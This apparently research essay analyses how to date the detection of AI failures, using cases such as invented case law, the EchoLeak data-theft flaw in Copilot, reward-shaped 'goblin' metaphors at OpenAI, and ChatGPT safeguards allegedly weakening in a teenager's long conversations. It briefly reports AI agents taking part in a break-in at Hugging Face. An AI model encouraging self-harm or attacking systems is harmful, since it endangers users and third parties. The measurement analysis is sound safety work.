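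The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists *ChatGPT Provided Non-Existent Citations and Links when Prompted by Users* and *ChatGPT Reportedly Produced False Court Case Law Presented by Legal Counsel* as separate incidents. It treats a similar event as a variant of a known incident only if the causes, the harms and the AI system are all the same. The harms differ here, since a forum user lost a little time in the first incident and a court received false case law in the second.

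The AI Incident Database dates the invented references to 30 November 2022, the day of the release. The order of preference in its guide for editors is the date of the event, then the date of the first harm, then the date of the first report. The date of the first invented reference is unknown, but it is probably close to the release day.

Detection is best dated to the first warning or report specific enough that a reader would know what to check. OpenAI's launch warning was too general because it applied to every answer ChatGPT gave, but anyone who had read Msravi's post would know to look up a court decision before citing it. By this standard, the latency for invented case law was at most 31 days, not 105 or 176.

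Two more reports appeared in January 2023, more than five weeks before LoDuca's filing. On 13 January, The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, described a study that ChatGPT had attributed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The writer searched for it for 20 minutes and asked an editor at *Science*, who had never heard of it. On 21 January, Hickman (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* that ChatGPT repeatedly gave false references on different research questions.

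At least 74 of the 105 days before Avianca's lawyers raised the alarm therefore reflect the slow spread of news rather than slow detection of the failure. By 27 May, Willison (2023) was discussing the case on his blog, and the danger became much better known, but it persisted. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) describes lawyers for the insurer State Farm who filed fictitious citations from an AI legal research tool. The opposing lawyers discovered them, as Avianca's lawyers had in their case three years earlier.

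### A flaw found before any known harm

Security researchers often search for flaws and find them before anyone has been harmed. In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook. The company named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives most of the later dates.

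| Event | Date (2025) | Days from Aim's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Aim finds the flaw and reports it | January | 0 to 30 |
| Microsoft attempts a first fix | April | 60 to 119 |
| Microsoft finds further problems | May | 90 to 150 |
| Aim and Microsoft publish | 11 June | 131 to 161 |

Microsoft published its advisory on the same day as Aim's report, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The date of the final repair is less certain. Security firm Field Effect dates the fixes to May, but Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft took five months to deal with the flaw, which would run into June. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* also gives about five months. Microsoft may have needed further work after the May fixes, or the five months may include the time up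 to publication.

All of these intervals start with the discovery, so none of them is a detection latency. They measure how long Microsoft took to repair the flaw and how long both companies waited to announce it. Gruss considered five months very slow and said one reason was the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

The start date is just as hard to determine, because Goldman does not say when the flaw entered Copilot. The earliest possible date is the product's launch, but a later change could have introduced the flaw, so the latency from introduction is unknown.

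Measuring latency from the first known occurrence gives zero for every flaw that a researcher discovers by triggering it. An occurrence counts no matter who sees it, so the first known one here was the successful test by Aim's researchers. They noticed the result at once, so the latency was zero. A flaw that had been in the product for ten years would get the same result as one introduced the day before, much as an outbreak appears to have no delay when the same record supplies both dates.

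Another option is to count only occurrences in ordinary use. Microsoft says that the EchoLeak flaw affected no customers. If so, EchoLeak had no first occurrence from which to measure latency. The drawback is that this rule would exclude the case from the data, just as starting the clock at first harm excludes failures repaired before they do any harm.

It is also hard to be certain that nobody exploited a flaw. Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's statement, and a company might not know that an attacker had copied its data. Aim's test therefore gives only the latest possible date for the first occurrence. Statisticians would call the date of that occurrence censored, because they know only that it happened by January 2025.

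For a failure present from release, the effort spent finding it may be more informative than the time between release and detection. Gruss said that he and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. If they had started a year earlier and the flaw was already present, they would presumably have found it a year earlier with the same skill and effort, and the latency would have been a year shorter only because of when they started.

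EchoLeak is therefore weaker evidence for iterative deployment than it first appears. Deployment gave the researchers a product to examine, but ordinary use did not reveal the flaw. They might have found it just as quickly in a pilot that gave them the same access but contained no confidential data.

### Does a new model restart the clock?

Some failures pass from one model to the next. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. This was mostly harmless, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually clear history of it.

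OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word a few times in the model's responses asked for it to be included, and the investigation found that its use had risen by 175% since the launch. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

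The increase was larger in GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that 66.7% of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures in Nerdy answers, and the habit had spread to other answers. It withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the root cause. Staff noticed the goblins again as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers.

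OpenAI does not give the exact launch dates, but GPT-5.1 launched in November, and GPT-5.5 presumably launched after mid-March because it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI published its account on 29 April.

| End event | One clock, from the launch of GPT-5.1 | New clock, from the launch of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first notices the habit in that model | 0 to 29 days | Below zero, since staff noticed it in testing |
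| OpenAI publishes its account | 150 to 179 days | At most about 45 days |

The single clock might have to start even earlier, because OpenAI says that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

The argument for restarting is that each model is a new product. OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5.5 separately and could have removed the habit before release. The existing mitigation, withdrawing the Nerdy personality, reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 but was not enough for GPT-5.5, which mentioned them more often even without that personality. GPT-5.5 therefore had a new failure under the same-mitigation test.

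But the cause had not changed. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, and it believes the habit can reinforce itself when one model's answers are used to train later ones. Removing the faulty reward and filtering the examples would address the problem in every model. If the same test is applied to this mitigation, the problem was one failure.

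Restarting the clock with each new model also caps the measured latency. A developer that replaces its model every ten weeks could never record a latency above 70 days, however long a fault had persisted across models. If a fault goes unnoticed through two such models and a user finds it a week after the third is released, the latency is seven days on the restarted clock and 147 days on a clock that has run since the first release. The developer would appear to detect faults faster simply because it released models more often.

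Restarting the clock for each new model can also count one discovery several times. Once OpenAI knew about the goblins in GPT-5.1, its staff could spot them much more easily in GPT-5.5. Recording both as fast detections would improve OpenAI's average detection time even if it had not become better at finding unfamiliar failures.

Software security has a rule for a similar problem. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers how the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives known software flaws a reference number, might apply to machine learning. Programs can inherit a flaw from a shared protocol, the set of rules they use to exchange information. The protocol gets a single number if there is no secure way to use it; otherwise, each faulty program gets its own.

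Applied to AI, the rule would use one clock for failures shared by every model of a certain type. Wrong answers are probably an example, since GPT-3 gave them before ChatGPT did. GPT-5.5's goblins were avoidable, so they would get a new clock. The rule is a sensible way to decide who has to repair a flaw, but it works less well for measuring latency because it discards the time an avoidable fault went unnoticed.

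The single clock is better for testing iterative deployment, with any later detection of the same fault recorded as a recurrence. The release of the next model can also be too late a deadline for learning from the last one. OpenAI noticed the goblin habit within a month of launching GPT-5.1 and had an explanation before it published its account in April. But it found that explanation only after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so the failure reached that model too.

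### What each rule costs

The case of the invented court decisions supports counting a launch warning as detection only if it is specific enough for someone to check for the failure. Analysts then have to judge how specific a warning was, usually after they know what went wrong, and they may disagree. Developers also get no credit under this rule for a broad warning, even though it is better than none.

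For flaws like EchoLeak, latency should be measured from when the flaw was introduced, and the finder's own test should count only as the latest date the failure could have first occurred. This keeps the case in the data and avoids a meaningless latency of zero. However, EchoLeak then has no numerical latency until Microsoft says when the flaw entered Copilot. Even then, a long latency might show only that no skilled person had looked for the flaw.

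Measuring latency from the release of the first affected model, without restarting at each new model, prevents frequent releases from hiding how long a fault has existed. But it requires evidence that the models share the fault. OpenAI needed access to its training data and rewards to establish this for the goblins. An outsider who saw two models make the same mistake could not tell whether the newer one had inherited it or acquired it independently, and would have to report the latency from each model's release.

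## Failures that appear when people use a system in new ways

A fault in a system can be harmless until people start using the system for something else. Suppose a translation assistant leaves the English word "once" unchanged when it translates into Spanish, where *once* means eleven. The company releases it on 1 January 2025, and for a year people use it only for restaurant menus, none of which contain the word. On 1 January 2026, a Spanish-speaking patient uses it to translate a medicine label and reads that she should take a tablet eleven times a day. She takes too many tablets on 3 January and reports the mistake on 6 January.

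The fault lay dormant for 365 days after release, until a new use activated it. The first complaint came five days later, so the latency to the first complaint is 370 days measured from release or five days measured from the new use.

A failure belongs to this class only if the system has stayed the same. A camera tool for reading labels, had the company added one, would be an update, and the clock would start when users received it. If the company had only begun to advertise in pharmacies, the failure would still come from a new use, even though the company had encouraged that use.

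Systems and their uses often change together, which makes it hard to tell which change led to a failure. A developer that has kept the old version can check by running the new requests on it. If the old version makes the same mistake, the fault existed before the update; otherwise, the update introduced it.

### Four possible start dates

Suppose the company calls a use common once it makes up 1% of requests, and requests about medicine labels reach that share on 1 March 2026.

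| Start event | Date | Days to the complaint of 6 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 January 2025 | 370 |
| First instance of the new use | 1 January 2026 | 5 |
| First harm | 3 January 2026 | 3 |
| The new use becomes common | 1 March 2026 | −54 |

The negative figure is good news because somebody found the fault while few people were translating labels. An analyst who discarded negative latencies as errors would lose the cases in which early use gave the most useful warning. As with any failure defined by a rate, the date also depends on the threshold, here 1%.

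In this example the first new use is also the first failure, but that is unusual. If the assistant made the mistake on one label in 200 and people translated ten labels a day, the first failure would come after about 20 days on average. Starting the clock at the first new use instead of the first failure would add those days to the measured time.

### Who is responsible for the dormant year?

A defender of iterative deployment would count only the five days, because the fault caused no failures before someone translated a label, and nobody can observe a failure that has not happened. The defender claims only that use will reveal failures, so a year without the relevant use is not evidence against iterative deployment.

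A critic would count all 370 days. Throughout 2025 the company exposed the public to a system that nobody had tested on medicine labels. The company could have foreseen that people would use the system to translate these labels, and companies should test foreseeable uses before release.

For a large product, the defender's claim that the fault caused no failures before the new use is often false, because most "new" uses are rare uses that have grown. The claim is true here because it is assumed in this example. On a system with 100 million requests a day, a use that makes up one request in a million occurs 100 times a day. If one in a hundred of those requests fails, there is about one failure a day, and if one failure in 10,000 draws a complaint, the expected wait for a complaint is about 27 years. If the use then grows a thousandfold, the expected wait falls to ten days. The use will look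 new and the detection will look fast, even though the failure had been happening every day for years.

Testers can also cause a failure deliberately and observe it before any user encounters it. An employee with a medicine label could have found the translation fault in a minute. The defender therefore has to argue that nobody could reasonably have thought of trying a label, which is a claim about foreseeability rather than observability.

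The defender has a stronger case about what iterative deployment promises. A fault found five days after an unpredicted use begins fits well with OpenAI's 2023 argument about the limits of lab testing. But OpenAI also expects problems to appear while they are small, and a gradual release helps less with that here. A company that grows from a thousand users to a million learns about whatever those people do at each stage. If a new use begins after the system has reached everyone, the early failures will be few only if the use spreads slowly, and one popular video could give a million people the idea in a weekend.

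The critic is right that the company exposed users to an untested system throughout 2025. But exposure to a dormant fault is only a risk, and nobody received a wrong dose that year. The size of the risk depended on how likely people were to start translating labels, so this premise also depends on what the company could have foreseen.

#### What "foreseeable" requires

Under a workable standard, a use is foreseeable on a certain date if the evidence available then would have led a competent tester to think it likely enough, or dangerous enough, to be worth trying. Being imaginable is not sufficient, since a tester with enough time could imagine almost any use.

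Whether a new use was predictable can depend on how broadly one describes it. Anyone could have predicted that people would translate things other than menus, but a tester could do little with that prediction. Hardly anyone would have predicted trouble with the words "take once a day". "People will translate medical instructions" is probably the fairest description, because a tester could have predicted it and written a test from it.

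A use can also become foreseeable after release. Suppose the company's records show that users began translating doctors' letters on 1 November 2025, 66 days before the complaint. From that date, the company had good reason to expect that users would translate medicine labels too. The critic has a strong case for counting those 66 days against the company, but a weaker case for counting the 304 days before them.

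Even when a company should have tested a use, the test might not have revealed the fault. Testers who try a use 100 times have a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. The critic's argument is therefore strong for the translation fault, which would have appeared on the first suitable label, but weaker for failures that are rare even within the new use.

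A tester could therefore have looked for the fault for 370 days, and the complaint came five days after use first activated it. If a report lists the 365 dormant days and the five days from activation to complaint separately, readers can work out both figures without anyone first having to decide what was foreseeable.

### Personal advice and long conversations

The translation assistant's history is easy to date because the example is invented. The growth of emotional conversations with ChatGPT is a real case and much harder to date. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said that requests for personal advice had become more common over the previous year, and that such use had not been a primary focus a year earlier. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this research was not yet part of its pre-launch checks.

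In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a failure that such use can bring out. ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, and parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. The failure requires both a long conversation and a sensitive subject, so neither a long conversation about computer code nor a single question about suicide would reveal it.

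Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI the same day over the death of their son Adam, according to the court's stamp on their *Complaint* (2025). The following account comes from their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) and consists of allegations, not findings. Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. In late fall he began telling it about his anxiety and distress. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped.

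OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court filing of 25 November, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with similar ones and paused all twelve until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

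The dispute over what caused Adam's death matters only if detection latency is measured from the first harm. Whatever happened in his conversations, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken. The 100 referrals to help don't rule out weakening in his case, because OpenAI says its safeguards work at first but may fail later.

| Start event | Date | Days to OpenAI's acknowledgement (26 August 2025) |
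|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | 30 November 2022 | 1,000, if the first version had the fault |
| GPT-4o's launch | 13 May 2024 | 470, if GPT-4o had the fault at launch |
| First long conversation that brings out the failure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Personal advice becomes common | Between May 2024 and May 2025 | 116 to 481 |
| Adam Raine begins to confide in ChatGPT (alleged) | Late fall 2024 | 249 to 298 |
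| Adam Raine's death (OpenAI denies causing it) | 11 April 2025 | 137 |

"Late fall" here means 1 November to 20 December. The date when Adam began to confide in ChatGPT is useful for his case, but the new use almost certainly began earlier, with other people. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to respond supportively when someone says they want to hurt themselves, so it at least expected such messages by then.

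No one outside OpenAI can date the first harm. Adam Raine's parents allege that he was harmed well before he died, and other users may have been harmed earlier without anyone connecting it to a chatbot. His parents learned of his conversations with ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death.

The date range for when personal advice became common is wide because OpenAI compared May 2025 only with a year earlier. OpenAI also did not specify whether it meant an increase in the number of these conversations or in their share of all conversations. If ChatGPT's user base doubled and people's habits stayed the same, the number would double without any change in the share.

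#### Was the system unchanged?

This case fits the class imperfectly because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times while its use was changing. The Raines argue that OpenAI's changes caused the failure. They allege that ChatGPT's guidelines required it to refuse requests for self-harm content until 8 May 2024, when OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to give distressed users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources and not end the conversation. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the list of prohibited content, although the rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm.

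If the February revision introduced the failure, this was an update failure with a latency of 195 days from revision to acknowledgement. But new rules do not change a model until the developer trains or instructs it to follow them, so the model may have changed on a different date. The Raines also point to GPT-4o's memory, which stored personal details from one conversation for use in later ones. A user may confide more in a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, in which case the feature helped create the new use.

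OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by running the same long conversations through the versions it deployed before and after each change. Outsiders can no longer run this test in ChatGPT because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

#### Earlier end dates

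OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that long conversations weaken the safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the phrase to Gizmodo the next day (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). OpenAI did not say in either statement when it learned this, so it could have been a week or a year before the acknowledgement.

Some evidence was public 19 days earlier. According to the Raines, OpenAI published results on 7 August 2025 from two tests of how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 100% on the test that used single questions but 73.5% on the one that continued over several exchanges. If this counts as the first public report, the latency from GPT-4o's launch is 451 days. But the longer test may have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. A reader would also have had to compare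 the two scores to notice the problem.

OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break from long chats before the acknowledgement. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* links them to months of scrutiny over users who became dependent or delusional after prolonged use. The reminders suggest that OpenAI already saw long sessions as a risk, but a reminder to rest does not show that the safeguards get weaker. It is too general to count as detection by the standard applied earlier to warnings about wrong answers.

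Internal signals may have appeared much earlier. The Raines allege that in December 2024, OpenAI's moderation software flagged two or three messages a week in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, and that by April it flagged more than 20 a week. Counting a December flag as detection would give a latency of 202 to 232 days from GPT-4o's launch. But a flag on a message about self-harm mainly shows that a user may be in danger. To detect the failure, someone also had to check whether ChatGPT's answers still followed the rules.

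The first private complaint is just as uncertain. According to TechObserver, Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI on 6 May 2026, alleges that the company failed to respond to four notifications about suicide that it received in 2025. Even if he is right, other users may have complained earlier, and only they and OpenAI would know.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI, in a court filing, attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. "Unforeseeable" is one of several alternatives, so OpenAI's defence does not depend on it alone. A court has to decide who is liable, so it may apply a different standard from the one a safety researcher needs.

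OpenAI had plainly foreseen that users might bring up suicide and self-harm, because it had trained its models to handle statements about self-harm since early 2023 and, as Thubron notes, its terms of service prohibited users from asking for advice on suicide. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Whoever wrote it evidently thought that people might turn to the chatbot instead of to one another.

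OpenAI's better argument is that it foresaw conversations about suicide but not how long they would last. A tester in early 2024 might reasonably have expected someone in distress to send a few messages rather than confide in ChatGPT for hours a day over several months. Yet a chatbot is built for conversation, and GPT-4o could remember earlier conversations. "Some people will discuss suicidal thoughts at length" seems to describe the use fairly and specifically enough to test. If the Raines' account of the test results is right, tests lasting several exchanges could reveal at least part of the problem without waiting for users to find it. It is less clear when OpenAI first had such tests, or whether its staff would have thought to use them before GPT-4o's launch.

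The argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the new use is much weaker after May 2025, because OpenAI had itself described the growth in people seeking personal advice. At least 116 days passed between OpenAI recognising this use and acknowledging the failure. It could have looked for faults that the use might trigger during that time, and it may have done so, since it has not said when it learned what it knows.

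In a more recent lawsuit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days. IBTimes UK notes that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. If the allegations are true, what was foreseeable in 2024 would hardly matter to this case, because by then OpenAI had known for months that people brought such decisions to ChatGPT.

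Use of ChatGPT for personal advice also grew late in the product's expansion. The Raines quote Altman saying in April 2025 that iterative deployment means "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". By then, even a use limited to one in a thousand weekly users would have involved half a million people.

### The usage data that would date the change

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users belong to more than one group. Based on ChatGPT's weekly user count in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

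These estimates describe one moment, so they cannot show when the change happened. If the share with signs of emotional attachment was 0.05% in May 2024, it had since tripled, but if it was 0.15% all along, only the number of users had grown. OpenAI also warned that later measurements may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change.

The method matters because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of attachment, and software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.235% of users, and more than two in five of those flags will be wrong. If a new version of the software wrongly flags 0.2% of the others instead, the total rises by 43% even though nobody has changed how they use ChatGPT, and an analyst could easily mistake that rise for a new use.

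To determine accurately when the change happened, OpenAI would have to apply one version of the software to a random sample of stored conversations from every week since ChatGPT's release. For each week, it would need to measure the share and number of users who sought personal advice and the length of their conversations. It would also need to record which model answered, because a jump on the day of an update would suggest that the update encouraged the use, while a steady rise between updates would suggest that users changed their behavior on their own. If OpenAI also checked a sample of the answers against its rules, it could estimate when the first failures occurred.

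Outsiders rarely have data on when a new use became common, because the conversations are private. Lawsuits reveal only a few of them. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, and his family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts can show when one person's use changed, but not when that use became common. OpenAI could publish weekly totals without releasing anyone's conversations, as it did for a single period in October 2025.

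## Comparing latencies across many failures

The claim that gradual release reveals failures early is about failures in general, so a single latency cannot test it, even if carefully dated. An analyst has to collect many latencies and summarise them, usually with a median. The choice of dates can then determine which of two developers looks better.

### Two developers and four rankings

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each had three failures: one present from release, one introduced by an update and one that appeared when people found a new use for the system. Alder has few users and reads every message they send. Birch has millions of users, works through complaints slowly and is reluctant to admit mistakes. The table gives the day of each event, counted from when that failure was introduced.

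| Failure (invented data) | First occurrence | First complaint | Recognition | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, present from release | 60 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Alder, from an update | 10 | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Alder, from a new use | 300 | 320 | 325 | 327 |
| Birch, present from release | 0 | 12 | 50 | 140 |
| Birch, from an update | 0 | 3 | 20 | 80 |
| Birch, from a new use | 200 | 208 | 260 | 400 |

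These six failures give the following median latencies:

| Start and end | Alder | Birch | Faster developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to first complaint | 90 days | 12 days | Birch |
| Introduction to recognition | 94 days | 50 days | Birch |
| First occurrence to recognition | 25 days | 50 days | Alder |
| Introduction to acknowledgement | 95 days | 140 days | Alder |

Changing only the start date reverses the ranking. The median time from introduction to recognition is 50 days for Birch and 94 for Alder. From first occurrence to recognition, Birch's median is still 50 days, but Alder's falls to 25 because its few users took between 10 and 300 days to trigger each fault.

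Changing only the end date also reverses the ranking. Measured from introduction, Birch was faster than Alder to recognise failures but slower to acknowledge them, because it waited 60 to 140 days after recognising each one, while Alder never waited more than two days.

The medians also depend on the mix of failures. Suppose two other developers both recognise update failures 20 days after introduction and new-use failures after 300. If one has six update failures and four new-use failures, and the other has four and six, their medians are 20 and 300 days. The medians differ only because of what their customers happened to do. Comparing the developers separately for each origin avoids this, but few developers will have enough documented failures of each kind for a reliable comparison.

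### Failures that nobody has found yet

Alder and Birch probably have other failures that nobody has noticed, so neither table includes them. Statisticians distinguish two ways such gaps arise.

A latency is right-censored if the analyst knows about the failure but the end event has not happened when data collection stops. For example, if a user complains about a fault and Birch has not acknowledged it when data collection stops 100 days later, the latency to acknowledgement is more than 100 days. The failure still has a row in the data, with a minimum latency instead of an exact one.

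Right truncation means that the failure is missing from the data. This is the usual problem with detection latency, because a failure normally enters the data only when somebody detects it.

A simple model shows how much truncation can distort an average. Suppose a system has many failures from the day of its release, and each undetected failure has the same chance of being detected on any day. The detection times then follow an exponential distribution. Let the true mean be *m* days, and let data collection stop *T* days after release. Then

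share of failures detected = 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

mean latency of the detected failures = *m* − *T* / (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1)

If the true mean latency is 200 days and data collection stops after 100, people have detected 39% of the failures, with a mean latency of about 46 days. An analyst who averaged the recorded latencies would make detection look more than four times as fast as it is.

Readers can check the 46 days without the second formula. A failure still undetected on day 100 will take another 200 days to detect on average, because its daily chance of detection has not changed. The undetected 61% will therefore average 300 days in total. For the overall mean to be 200, the 39% detected by then must average about 46.

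The recorded mean is also nearly useless for telling slow detection from very slow detection:

| True mean latency | Share detected within 100 days | Mean latency of the detected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 99% | 19 days |
| 200 days | 39% | 46 days |
| 2,000 days | 5% | 50 days |

Increasing the true mean time to detection from 200 days to 2,000 raises the recorded mean by only four days. When detection is slow, the few detections that happen within the 100 days are spread almost evenly across them, so they average about 50 days whatever the true mean is.

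Truncation can also create a trend where none exists. Suppose a developer's failures take 200 days to detect on average in every release, and an analyst collects data today on three releases. The mean recorded latency is 193 days for a release from 1,000 days ago, 137 days for one from 400 days ago, and 46 days for one from 100 days ago. The developer could publish these figures in good faith as evidence that it now finds failures four times faster, but the figures differ only because people have had less time to find failures in the newer releases.

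One remedy is to average only the detections made in the first 100 days after each release. All three releases then have a mean of 46 days, and the false trend disappears. But this mean would also barely change after a real improvement. If the true mean fell from 2,000 days to 200, the recorded mean would fall only from 50 to 46. The number of failures found within 100 days would rise about eightfold, so the count is a better indicator than the mean, provided that newer releases do not contain more failures.

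#### Methods that use the undetected cases

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include right-censored cases. The Kaplan–Meier method goes through the detection dates in order and asks, on each one, what share of the failures still undetected that morning was detected that day. Cox regression compares the rates of detection in different groups, such as gradual and sudden releases. If detection times are exponential, there is an even simpler estimate:

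estimated mean latency = total days all failures spent undetected / number of detections

Suppose the system in the example had 1,000 failures. The 393 that were detected averaged about 46 days undetected, and the other 607 spent 100 days each, so the total is roughly 78,800 days. Dividing by 393 gives about 200 days, the correct answer.

However, the analyst would have to know about the 607. The answer depends mostly on the total number of failures, which nobody has observed. From the same detections, an analyst who believed the system had 500 failures in all would get about 73 days, and one who believed it had 2,000 would get about 455.

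Other methods account for truncation by calculating how likely each latency was, given that detection happened before the cut-off. They work without the number of undetected failures but require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and their estimates can be very imprecise. In the example, even if the analyst correctly assumed an exponential distribution, 393 detections would give a 95% range for the true mean from roughly 120 to more than 600 days.

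Two teams searching independently can roughly estimate how many failures exist. If one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second team has found 30% of the first team's failures. If it also found 30% of all failures, there are about 100 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because some failures are hard for both teams to find.

Some evidence suggests that the number of undetected failures is large. Li and colleagues sorted records of AI coding agents into failure modes, and at least 338 of the 738 failing sessions contained a mode that appeared in no other session. The Good–Turing formula, a standard estimate, takes that share, at least 46%, as the chance that the next failing session will contain a mode not yet on the list.

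A developer can avoid the guesswork by planting faults. If an outside tester adds 50 harmless faults to a system and staff find 20 of them within 100 days, the other 30 are right-censored rather than truncated, and the Kaplan–Meier method works normally. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and testers may struggle to invent faults as obscure as the real ones.

### What software security can and cannot measure

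Researchers in software security were collecting dates for flaws long before ChatGPT existed. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, tried to find out whether a good record in handling flaws reflects skill or chance. Their model has six events, and CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines each one. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.) The events are:

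- the software's maker learns of the flaw
- the maker has a fix ready
- someone installs the fix
- the public learns of the flaw
- someone publishes a working method of attack
- someone observes an actual attack

The six events in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* could happen in 720 orders, but only 70 fit the model's assumptions. The maker must know of a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and must prepare the fix before anyone can install it. The other assumptions are that the maker learns immediately of anything the public knows, and that the public learns immediately of a published method of attack.

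CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates a baseline for luck by treating every possible next event as equally likely. The first event can be any of four: the maker learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, someone publishes a method of attack, or someone observes an attack. The maker learns of the flaw before any attack unless the attack comes first, so the baseline for that order is 75%. For the fix to be installed before the public learns of the flaw, three steps must happen before either public awareness or a published method: the maker learns of the flaw, the maker prepares the fix, and the fix is installed. Each step has a one-in-three chance, so the baseline is 1/27, or 3.7%.

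| Order of events | Baseline frequency |
|---|---|
| Maker learns before an observed attack | 75% |
| Fix is ready before an observed attack | 37.5% |
| Maker learns before the public | 33.3% |
| Fix is in place before an observed attack | 18.7% |
| Fix is in place before the public learns | 3.7% |

A company that knew of three-quarters of its flaws before anyone attacked them would therefore have done no better than the baseline. CERT/CC measures skill as

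skill = (observed frequency − baseline frequency) / (1 − baseline frequency)

If fixes were in place before attacks for 95% of flaws, the score would be 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The baseline is a convention, since nobody has shown that the events are equally likely, and a different convention gives different figures. The public learns before an attack 67% of the time if each next event is equally likely, but 59% of the time if each of the 70 orders is equally likely.

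Comparing orders is attractive for AI failures because the analyst needs to know only which event came first. But CERT/CC deliberately left the flaw's creation and discovery out of its model, so the model can't show how long the flaw went unnoticed. The model also assumes that once the public knows about a flaw, the maker does too. This assumption fails for the break-in at Hugging Face, which the public knew about four days before OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in it. When a report names the flawed program, the maker knows the problem is its own, but nobody knew at first whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

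Even for ordinary software, the data seldom cover all six events. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* used data on Microsoft's flaws from 2017 to 2020, and could check only whether a fix was ready before the public knew about a flaw and whether one was ready before attacks.

#### The dates behind 3,758 exploited flaws

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center tried to compute how long attackers had used individual security flaws before a fix was available. In November 2026, they had evidence of attacks on 3,758 flaws.

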